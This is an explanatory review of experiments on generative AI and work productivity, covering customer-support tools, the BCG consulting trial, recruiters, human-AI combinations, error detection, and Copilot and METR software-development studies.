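Workers who copy good answers may learn from them, or they may come to depend on the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could test this because the software company's support tool occasionally broke down for minutes or hours. During these outages, agents who had used the tool for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before getting it, while those who had used it for only a month were hardly faster. The improvement appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, which makes sense if people learn by trying a new reply and seeing how the customer reacts. But outages were rare and didn't happen at random, and the estimates are imprecise, so the results are better evidence that agents hadn't become dependent on the tool than of how much they had learned.

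*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) tested the same question more directly, in an online experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina. Participants received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. They had to study several sources of information and write a reply that explained the problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Immediately afterwards, everyone had to answer questions about the case without using AI, including one about the root cause of the problem.

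The assistant raised scores on the main task by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and by 0.83 among people with more, both very large effects. Most of the advantage disappeared in the follow-up. People with less education who had used AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, and the difference among the more educated was too small to distinguish from zero. AI users learned at least as much about the case as people who had worked through it alone, but much less than the quality of their replies would suggest.

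Participants who relied heavily on the assistant wrote good replies whether or not they put much work in themselves, but they did much better on the follow-up only if they had also engaged with the task. An employer who sees only the reply can't tell which of them engaged with it. The follow-up came minutes later and concerned the same case, so it measured participants' understanding of that case and is weak evidence about lasting skill.

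### Better work, and sometimes slower work

Some of the gain from AI is in quality, and studies that measure only time miss it. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, ran an experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. (The later journal version lists 791 participants, of whom 776 gave complete data.) In one-day online workshops in 2024, participants worked on real problems from their own business units, such as developing ideas for new products or packaging. They worked alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist, with or without a GPT-4-based assistant. Experts who didn't know which group a proposal came from rated its quality from 1 to 10.

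According to the journal version of *The Cybernetic Teammate*, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than individuals without AI, individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher (about 10%), and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher. One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, but the difference between pairs with and without AI could easily be chance. With AI, the technical specialists' proposals also became less technical and the commercial specialists' less commercial, until the two were hard to tell apart.

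Many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals, while others kept none and used the AI only for ideas or feedback. Proposals by individuals with AI were nearly 900 words long, compared with 380 for those without it, so the experts may have rewarded length or polish. But among people without AI, longer proposals didn't get higher ratings. The short ideas that participants listed before writing anything in full were also better with AI.

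Those lists allow a direct test of how well people choose. Each participant or pair came up with five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time and people with AI about 37% of the time, compared with 20% for picking at random. The AI users' final proposals were still better because they had better ideas to choose from, but they lost part of that advantage by choosing less well. They may have been less familiar with ideas they hadn't thought of themselves, or the AI may have praised all five.

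In a trial reported in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh and colleagues, 2025), physicians decided how to manage written patient cases. Those with GPT-4 took 119 seconds longer per case than those without it, but scored 6.5 percentage points higher (for example, 46.5% of the available marks instead of 40%).

The two extra minutes per case add up to an hour for every 30 cases. Measured in cases per hour, the AI reduced productivity, but the physicians without it might have needed more than two extra minutes to do as well, if they could have done so at all. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on what the physicians without AI lost points for. Two minutes is little time to spend catching a dangerous drug interaction but a lot to spend tidying a treatment plan. The trial used written cases, so it can't show how much patients would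 benefit.

### Why weaker performers often gain most

Noy and Zhang found that when people submit an AI's draft almost unchanged, the quality of the result depends mostly on the AI, and people who would have done worse on their own gain more. The correlation between grades on the first and second tasks was 0.41 among people without ChatGPT and 0.14 among those with access to it. With ChatGPT, people who got low grades on the first task improved by one to two points on the seven-point scale, while those who got high grades stayed about the same.

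The gap between education groups in Argentina narrowed for the same reason. Without AI, people with more education scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than those with less. With AI, the difference was 0.14, three quarters smaller. A gap remained partly because the more educated people used the assistant somewhat better, for example by writing more detailed requests.

In customer support, the tool helped weaker agents most partly because its developers had marked which chats came from top agents and trained the model to favour replies like theirs. New and struggling agents could therefore pick up habits from its suggestions that top agents already had. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour, and less skilled and less experienced agents in general about 30% more. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents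 with more than six months' experience and no tool. The most skilled fifth didn't resolve more problems per hour, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. They still followed more suggestions over time, perhaps because clicking on an adequate reply is easier than writing a better one.

At Alibaba, the best performers lost more. Ni and colleagues divided the agents into fifths by their customer ratings before the experiment:

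| Effect of having the tool | Lowest-rated fifth | Middle fifth | Highest-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −6.4% | −10.9% | −3.9% |
| Length of the chat | −5.7% | −2.3% | no clear change |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | +0.81 | +0.08 | −0.28 |
| Repeat contacts within three days | no clear change | no clear change | +0.9 percentage points |

The differences in ratings are probably exaggerated. Some agents are in the bottom group because they had an unlucky month, and their ratings will tend to recover with or without AI. Likewise, the ratings of some agents at the top will fall. Comparing agents who have the tool with agents in the same fifth who don't would cancel this out, but the regression that Ni and colleagues describe doesn't include a separate trend for each fifth. Its estimate of the gain for the bottom group is 0.81 points, almost exactly the 0.80 by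 which the ratings of agents with the tool in that group rose between the two periods. That would mean none of the rise was recovery from bad luck, which is unlikely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for the same problem in their own data and found no strong sign of it.

Other measurements also suggest that the tool hindered Alibaba's best agents. When top agents used it, they took about 9% longer to reply over the whole chat, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes. Agents usually handle two or three chats at once, and top agents using the tool also seem to have spent more time in their other chats, although that estimate is less certain. The suggestions they received were about as accurate as other agents', and they decided on them just as quickly. Ni and colleagues suspect that a quick AI-written opening encouraged top agents to turn to another customer and lose the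 thread of the first conversation. If so, a suggestion can do harm beyond the few seconds it takes to read.

Weaker performers don't always gain the most, and the answer depends on what is measured. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, people with high and low grades on the first task both saved about 10 minutes, and only their gains in quality differed. Among people working alone at Procter & Gamble, those who regularly developed new products improved by 0.43 standard deviations with AI and those who rarely did improved by 0.32, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups scored almost the same without AI, so there was little gap for it to close.

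In some settings, the strongest people gain most from AI. Cruces and colleagues mention a university debating competition in which AI helped the more able participants more, and a field experiment by Otis and colleagues that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. The adviser had no clear effect on average revenue or profit, because businesses that had been doing well gained and those that had been doing badly lost. While a press release is finished once the draft is good enough, business advice helps only if the owner picks the part that suits the business and carries it out, and a struggling owner may be less able to tell good advice from bad.

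## Errors that users do not notice

An assistant that makes fewer errors can still leave more of them in the finished work if its errors are harder to spot. Suppose 30% of one assistant's drafts are faulty and its users catch 98% of the faulty ones, while 5% of another's are faulty and its users catch 40%. In every thousand pieces of work, 6 would still be faulty with the first assistant and 30 with the second.

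Users could catch more errors if they knew where the AI tends to fail and checked hardest there. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that an AI with high average accuracy can still be hard to use productively because users can't easily tell where it is reliable.

### The consulting experiment

The idea of a jagged frontier comes from an experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 758 consultants who took part in 2023. Each first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to do the main task without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it well.

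About half of the consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. The work had 18 parts, including listing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The researchers had already checked that GPT-4 did this kind of work well from simple requests.

The others had to advise a fictional company's chief executive on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They got a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the conclusion. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4, given the instructions and the files, would reach the wrong answer. Both tasks seemed to the consultants like their ordinary work.

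| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe task: quality (1 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe task: parts completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe task: minutes to reach the last part | 83.7 | 60.6 | 64.9 |
| Brand case: correct | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brand case: minutes | 37.7 | 30.9 | 26.2 |
| Brand case: persuasiveness (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe task, the two groups of consultants with GPT-4 took on average about 25% less time to reach the last part. Quality scores were 30% higher with GPT-4 alone and 34% higher with GPT-4 and the overview. The graders were business students, who might have been too impressed by fluent text, so the researchers had people trained in shoe design grade the answers again. They found slightly larger gains of 36% and 39%. When designers rated single shoe ideas for creativity alone, the gains were only 12% and 14%.

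Consultants who scored in the bottom half on the baseline task improved by 31% with AI, and those in the top half improved by 11%, according to the HBS AI Institute's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). Some of the difference is probably due to low scorers who were unlucky on the baseline task and would have improved without AI.

On the brand case, both AI groups finished sooner than the control group but were wrong more often. They could have ignored GPT-4, but almost everyone with access used it. The group given the prompting overview did worst. Its difference from the other AI group could be chance, but the overview clearly didn't protect people from errors, so a course that teaches prompting but not how to check the answers may do harm.

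The wrong answers were also hard to recognise from the writing. Graders who didn't know the right brand scored each recommendation for clarity, coherence and persuasiveness. Wrong recommendations scored about 7 out of 10 when the consultant had GPT-4 and 5.3 when they didn't. Correct recommendations by consultants without AI averaged 6.0. A manager who judged by the quality of the argument would therefore tend to prefer a wrong answer written with AI to a right one written without it.

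The break-even error costs for the two AI groups are:

GPT-4: (37.7 − 30.9) / (0.845 − 0.706) ≈ 49 minutes

GPT-4 and overview: (37.7 − 26.2) / (0.845 − 0.600) ≈ 47 minutes

Over a hundred such cases, consultants with GPT-4 alone save 680 minutes but give 14 more companies the wrong advice, which is about 49 minutes saved per additional error. Redoing a case takes about 38 minutes, so GPT-4 saves time overall only if a colleague can discover the mistake and explain it within about 10 minutes. If the client has already put money into the wrong brand, the loss is far greater than the value of the time saved.

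This was one case, chosen because GPT-4 failed at it, so it doesn't show how often consultants meet such cases, which determines whether they gain overall. Suppose a wrong recommendation wastes ten hours. A consultant using GPT-4 would then lose about 77 minutes on average on the brand case, compared with the roughly 23 minutes saved on the shoe task. Someone who couldn't tell the two kinds of work apart would still save time overall if fewer than about one in four jobs were like the brand case, even without counting the better quality on the other jobs.

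The best current models might well solve the 2023 case. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested models on 615 questions from business-school case studies, and the top ones scored above 87%. Within one family of models, scores rose by about 23 percentage points in two years. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of such tests, concludes that the frontier is still jagged. It lists calibration, which means knowing how likely one is to be right, among the advantages people still have over AI. When an AI can't tell which of its answers are doubtful, the user has to work that out.

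### Over-trust and low stakes

The HBS AI Institute attributes the failure on the brand case to over-reliance. Too much trust in GPT-4 would produce this pattern, because consultants who believed it was as good at the brand case as at other work had little reason to reread the interviews.

However, Lijo points out that even consultants who knew exactly how unreliable GPT-4 was might have checked very little if a wrong answer did them little harm. Everyone who made an honest effort, except the bottom 5% of performers, got recognition that counted towards their bonus. The top 20% also got a favourable mention to their supervisors. These rewards gave consultants some incentive to be accurate, but much less than the risk of misleading a real client would. But BCG's performance reviews don't reward finishing early, so consultants had little to gain from checking less, apart from saving effort.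 To separate the two explanations, Lijo suggests varying the stakes or telling people the AI's error rate.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, come close to the first of these tests. In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong, and they could consult an AI that was sometimes faulty. They accepted its faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Orland's *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Shaw and Nave found that incentives and feedback changed how well people did, but a faulty AI still made them less accurate. Low stakes are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although an experimenter's bonus is small compared with the damage from many mistakes at work.

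Some evidence also suggests that people weigh the effort of checking. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which the attention people paid to an AI's explanations depended on how hard the task was and how much they stood to gain. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations were easy to follow. People seem both to trust AI too much and to economise on effort, and the same person can easily do both.

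Over-trust would be temporary if people learned from experience when to trust an AI. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. The AI's early advice was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Those who didn't see it followed the reliable AI 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, so they had not learned from experience whether to trust the AI.

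The questions were hard enough that a separate group, choosing between two options, answered only 47% of them correctly, so participants had little knowledge to help them resist a false argument. Professionals know more about their own work, but they often learn the outcome late or never. A consultant who recommends the wrong brand may never find out that another would have grown faster.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

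An earlier experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022), did tell people how accurate their AI was. It tested whether a better AI makes people so much less attentive that their decisions get worse.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 job applications each and choose candidates purely on mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested this ability, so each decision had a right answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. They worked either without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and they knew its accuracy from the instructions. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback after each, and the other 32 counted.

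| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| AI recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a statistically significant difference. Their decisions were not clearly better, since the gap of one percentage point could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point score that also counted how confident the recruiters were, those with the 75% AI did about 0.2 points better, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Any advantage came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

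The experiment is therefore good evidence about attention but weak evidence that better AI leads to worse decisions. Even the result on attention isn't quite what the title suggests. The weaker AI made recruiters more careful, but the 85% AI didn't make them noticeably less careful than usual, since they spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. The 53% in the last row also fits poorly with the accuracy figures. Together they imply that recruiters overruled about 95% of the weaker AI's mistakes, which is hard to believe because recruiters working alone misjudged more than a quarter of candidates.

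Popular accounts have overstated the results. Recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than those with no AI, but Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, says they made worse ones. Judged by accuracy, recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI trusted it too little. Collins notes that they would have got 85% right by accepting every recommendation, but they overruled it so often that they got 74%.

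Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more confident about the difference in time. Besides the percentages, the instructions for the two AIs differed in only a few words. They described one as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other as having performed "well" and made "some". If such small changes in wording alter how long people look, a company could make its staff more careful just by describing a good AI more cautiously.

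### Better than the person, worse than the AI

The recruiters did better with the 85% AI than without it, but worse than the AI would have done alone. Many other experiments have found the same. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

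These results are consistent because they measure people using AI against different alternatives. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, people with the AI 69%, and the AI alone 73%. Using the AI improved people's accuracy by 14 percentage points but left them 4 points below the AI alone. A website that needs a person to make the decision therefore gains accuracy by giving that person the AI, but one that could leave the decision to the AI loses accuracy by adding a person.

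Productivity studies usually compare people with and without AI, so the gains they find are consistent with the meta-analysis. They also measure time, which accuracy scores leave out. A person with AI who is slightly less accurate than the AI alone may still finish far more work than before. On many jobs, the AI can't do the whole task, so using it alone isn't a real alternative.

People working with an AI sometimes do better than either would alone. In a test of classifying bird photographs, people alone got 81% right, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the combination scored on average 0.46 standard deviations higher than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 lower than the AI alone when the AI was better. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule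 the AI.

The BCG brand case is an exception, because consultants were good at it and still did worse with GPT-4. But it was a single question, which the researchers chose so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. By contrast, an AI that is less accurate than a person at classifying birds still correctly classifies many photographs that the person gets wrong.

The type of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination of person and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27 standard deviations. When they created something, such as a text or image, it did better by 0.19. This gain comes from 34 comparisons and its 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so it is not statistically clear, though the difference between the two kinds of task is. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creating content lets the AI do the routine parts and the person do the rest.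 In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

Most of these experiments predate the widespread use of chat assistants, but newer medical trials have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. However, the physicians using AI didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

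### Making errors easier to see

Large errors are easier to notice, but reviewers still often miss them. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to review them. The experts detected 29% of ratings that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. Errors are also easier to notice when they conflict with something else in the same document. In Lijo's test, AI reviewers caught 89% of wrong figures that repeated another company's number in the same brief, compared with 44 to 67% for other kinds of wrong figure.

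Citing sources should help readers notice an AI's errors, because it gives them something to compare the answer with. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 46 physicians and an AI that linked its answers to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each physician answered 16 questions about skin conditions without help, then saw the AI's answers, judged whether the sources supported them, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

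The sources were informative. The AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians judged that a source supported its answer, and on 65.8% where they didn't. But a source that seemed to support a wrong answer was dangerous:

| | A source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept their own answer | 34.8% | 92.0% |

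The comparison doesn't prove that the sources misled physicians. The second row covers only 48 decisions, the experiment had no group that saw answers without sources, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it. But the comparison does show that a citation helps readers catch an error only if they notice that the source doesn't support the claim. As a rough comparison, the AI alone was right on about 87.5% of the 192 questions with three physician ratings each, so physicians would probably have scored higher overall by always accepting its answer.

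Explanations have had mixed results. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested four kinds of support on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. The AI alone was right 60% of the time, and only people who saw explanations written by a language model did better. They agreed with 89.2% of the AI's right answers but corrected only 47.5% of its wrong ones.

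The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* recommends marking uncertain answers in borderline cases, which would tell people where to look. This can only work if the AI is uncertain about the answers it gets wrong, since a confident error would carry no mark. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested showing people the AI's two most likely answers on questions where its confidence was low. This helped them when the AI's preferred answer was right, but not when it was wrong. Another group answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers, which gave them less opportunity to copy its mistakes. They were 25 percentage points less accurate than the first group when the AI was right, and not clearly more accurate when it was wrong.

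Some designs prompt people to think before they accept a draft. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared two such prompts for people reviewing an AI's plans and drafts. People who had to consider the plan's assumptions were the most accurate at judging whether there were errors. Those who had to consider "what if" questions did worse than people with no prompt, so whether a prompt helps depends on what it makes people think about.

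Another approach is to collect the person's answer and the AI's answer separately and then combine them. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses on more than 2,100 written cases. Combined diagnoses from people and AI models were more accurate than those from either alone, because people and models tended to make different mistakes. A physician who reads the AI's diagnosis first may adopt its mistake, leaving no disagreement to reveal it. Working separately takes longer because the person has to do the whole task unaided, so it suits decisions where avoiding errors matters more than saving time.

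## Checking and repair in software development

Programmers can check an AI's work by running it, which consultants and recruiters can't do. Many software projects have automated tests, small programs that feed known inputs to the code and compare the results with the right answers. A failed test usually means there is a fault, but code that passes every test can still fail in cases nobody thought to test, or be hard for the next programmer to understand.

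A developer who gets code from an AI reads it, runs the tests, and then keeps it, fixes it, asks for another version or throws it away. The developer saves each set of changes as a commit, with a short description, and submits the commits for one piece of work as a pull request, a proposal to change the shared code. Another developer then reviews the pull request as a second check and may ask for corrections before merging it into the product.

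Developers discard most of the short suggestions that appear as they type. According to *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a research review, developers at the business-data company ZoomInfo accepted 33% of the suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, but only 20% of the suggested lines, so they mostly kept the shorter suggestions. At Accenture, developers accepted about 30% of suggestions. These rates don't measure how often the suggestions are wrong, because a developer may reject correct code that doesn't fit the plan and accept code with a hidden fault. Rejecting a short suggestion takes only a glance, as it does in customer support, but rejecting a few hundred lines takes much longer because the developer has to read and test them first.

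Checking has become a larger part of the job as AI writes more of the code. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from more than a quarter in 2024, and that engineers approved it.

### One set task, then three companies

The best-known gain comes from a task that suited the AI almost perfectly. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022 to write a simple web server, a program that receives requests for files and returns them. They gave Copilot to 45 of the programmers, chosen at random. The work was finished when it passed twelve automated tests, which everyone could see. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

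Those who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval: 21 to 89%). At that rate, a programmer with Copilot could write more than twice as many such servers in the same time. Only 35 people in each group completed the task and the survey, but the share who succeeded was slightly higher with Copilot, so dropouts are unlikely to explain the gain.

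The tests did most of the checking in this experiment, and nobody had to maintain the code afterwards. Peng and colleagues did not measure the code's quality beyond the tests. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which makes Copilot.

Other trials have mostly found smaller gains. Google's developers were about 21% faster with AI on a set task, according to *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024). In a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank, developers with Copilot completed tasks 42% faster.

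Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, measured developers' ordinary work instead. They combined three experiments in which companies randomly chose who got Copilot first:

| Company | Developers | Period | How access varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022 to April 2023 | About half got access |
| Accenture | 320 | July to December 2023 | 61% got access |
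| An unnamed electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | September to October 2023 | Everyone got access, on random dates |

Across the three companies, developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests per week. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 46%. They also made 14% more commits, which could be chance, and compiled their code (turned it into a working program) 38% more often. Less experienced developers gained more. In the journal version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui and colleagues note that results varied between the experiments.

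The interval is wide despite the thousands of participants, partly because a developer's output varies greatly from week to week and partly because many people ignored the invitation. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the invited developers signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails months later raised this to 42.5%. The 26% estimate applies to developers who actually used Copilot. For example, if an invitation raised use by 40 percentage points and average output by 10%, and had no other effect, the users' output must have risen by about 25%.

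Pull requests are an imperfect measure of output. A developer who splits one change into two pull requests doubles the count without doing any more work. To avoid this problem, researchers have to define the task before they decide who may use AI.

### Experienced developers in code they knew

For the METR trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and made about 1,500 commits each. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards.

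Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for that task. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging about two hours per task. METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. They recorded their screens and reported the time they spent, including any corrections after review.

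Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval of 2 to 39%. On average, both the experts and the developers had expected AI to save time:

| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

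The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They also had some sense of where AI would help, since they weren't slower with it on the tasks where they expected the largest savings. But they misjudged its average effect by about 40 percentage points, even after weeks of experience.

Peng and colleagues found an error in the opposite direction. Their participants guessed that Copilot had raised their productivity by 35%, well below the measured effect. The group without Copilot, who had only watched a one-minute video about it, also guessed 35% on average. Participants apparently learned little from using Copilot about how much time it saved them.

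### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes, using the recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence that five contributed, but they regard it as suggestive because the study had only 16 developers.

The AI's code was often not good enough. Developers accepted less than 44% of what it generated in Cursor. Three quarters said they read every line of AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded all the changes and did the work by hand. In recordings of 44 tasks with AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. On a task that takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, that would be about 11 minutes of checking and repair and 5 of waiting. The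 total of 16 minutes is close to the 19-minute slowdown, though developers also spent time writing requests and saved time on writing code and looking things up.

The size of the projects made good drafts less likely. Developers reported that the AI sometimes changed unrelated parts of the code, which they then had to find and undo. It also had no access to knowledge that nobody had written down. For example, one developer described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case in older data.

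The developers' expertise left AI little time to save, because their unaided time, H in the time formula, was already low. AI slowed them down more on kinds of tasks they knew well, and they found it more useful on less familiar work. One developer who had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a developer saves changes, thought a task involving them would have taken three more hours without AI.

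Over-optimism about AI helps explain why the developers kept using it when it was slowing them down. They were free to work by hand when AI was allowed, so if they had known about the slowdown, they could have avoided most of the lost time.

For nine other possible causes, the evidence was mixed or missing:

| Possible cause | What Becker and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| The experiment encouraged people to overuse AI | Some said so, but those who used AI normally were also slower |
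| The tasks were unusual | They were real work, but shorter than average |
| AI led developers to do more than the task required | They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time, which could be chance, but those who reported doing extra work were slowed down less |
| Developers chose the order of their tasks | Nobody reported doing one kind first, but a bias is possible |
| AI made the work slower but easier | Opinions differed; 69% kept using Cursor afterwards |
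| Pull requests were worse and needed more correction | The difference after review was small and could be chance |
| Developers lacked practice with AI | No clear improvement in the first 50 hours with Cursor; the one developer with more experience was faster with AI |
| Waiting took too long | It took 4% of the time, and only a minority complained |
| The models generated too little text per request to do their best | The trial didn't test this |

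Six other explanations for the slowdown are unlikely. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it, so an unfamiliar editor didn't cause the slowdown. Developers who finished all their assigned tasks were 21% slower with AI, and timing the work from the recordings instead of the developers' reports gave a slowdown of 25%. Developers used AI when it was forbidden in only 3 of 54 recordings, and they used it on most tasks where it was allowed. Other statistical methods gave similar results, and the developers had mostly used leading models.

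### How often AI helped

An average slowdown of 19% doesn't mean that AI slowed down most tasks. Each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. Suppose two tasks took one and three hours with AI, and two similar tasks took two and four hours without it. The average saving is an hour, but there are two ways it could have happened. AI may have cut a two-hour task to one hour and a four-hour task to three, helping both times. Or it may have cut a four-hour task to one hour and stretched a two-hour task to three.

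Using this reasoning, Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on between 3% and 82% of the tasks in METR's trial. AI might have saved a little time on most tasks and wasted a lot on a few, or it might have slowed down nearly all of them. A developer may therefore correctly remember many successes and still have lost time overall.

The average slowdown depends on how it is calculated. METR's 19% compares times on a logarithmic scale, which gives a short task as much weight as a long one. Lijo estimates that developers spent 24% more hours in total with AI. This estimate corrects for difficulty, because the tasks with AI allowed happened to be somewhat harder. Developers had expected them to take 116 minutes by hand, compared with 106 for the others. Without the correction, the increase would be 34%.

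Lijo also recalculates the interval around the 19% slowdown with a method suited to so few developers. The new interval runs from −0.2% to 42%, so it just includes zero. This makes the slowdown less certain, but not the developers' misjudgement, because even the lower end is far from the 20% saving they believed they had made.

There is no sign that the extra time led to better code. After review, developers spent 14.9 minutes per task on corrections when AI was allowed and 9.7 minutes when it wasn't, although this difference could be due to chance.

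### Developers who won't work without AI

AI coding tools improved quickly during 2025, and METR (2026) began a second experiment that August. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, including smaller and newer ones. When AI was allowed, task time fell by an estimated 18% among returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and 4% among new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings are probably larger than these estimates.

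Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part for that reason. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

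Random assignment can't correct for this, because it happens only after a developer submits a task. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time on 50 of them and makes no difference on the rest, so the true average saving is 25%. If the developer holds back 30 of the tasks where AI helps, the experiment includes only 20 tasks where it helps and all 50 where it doesn't, and the measured saving falls to 14%. That result would be accurate for the 70 submitted tasks but too low for the developer's work as a whole.

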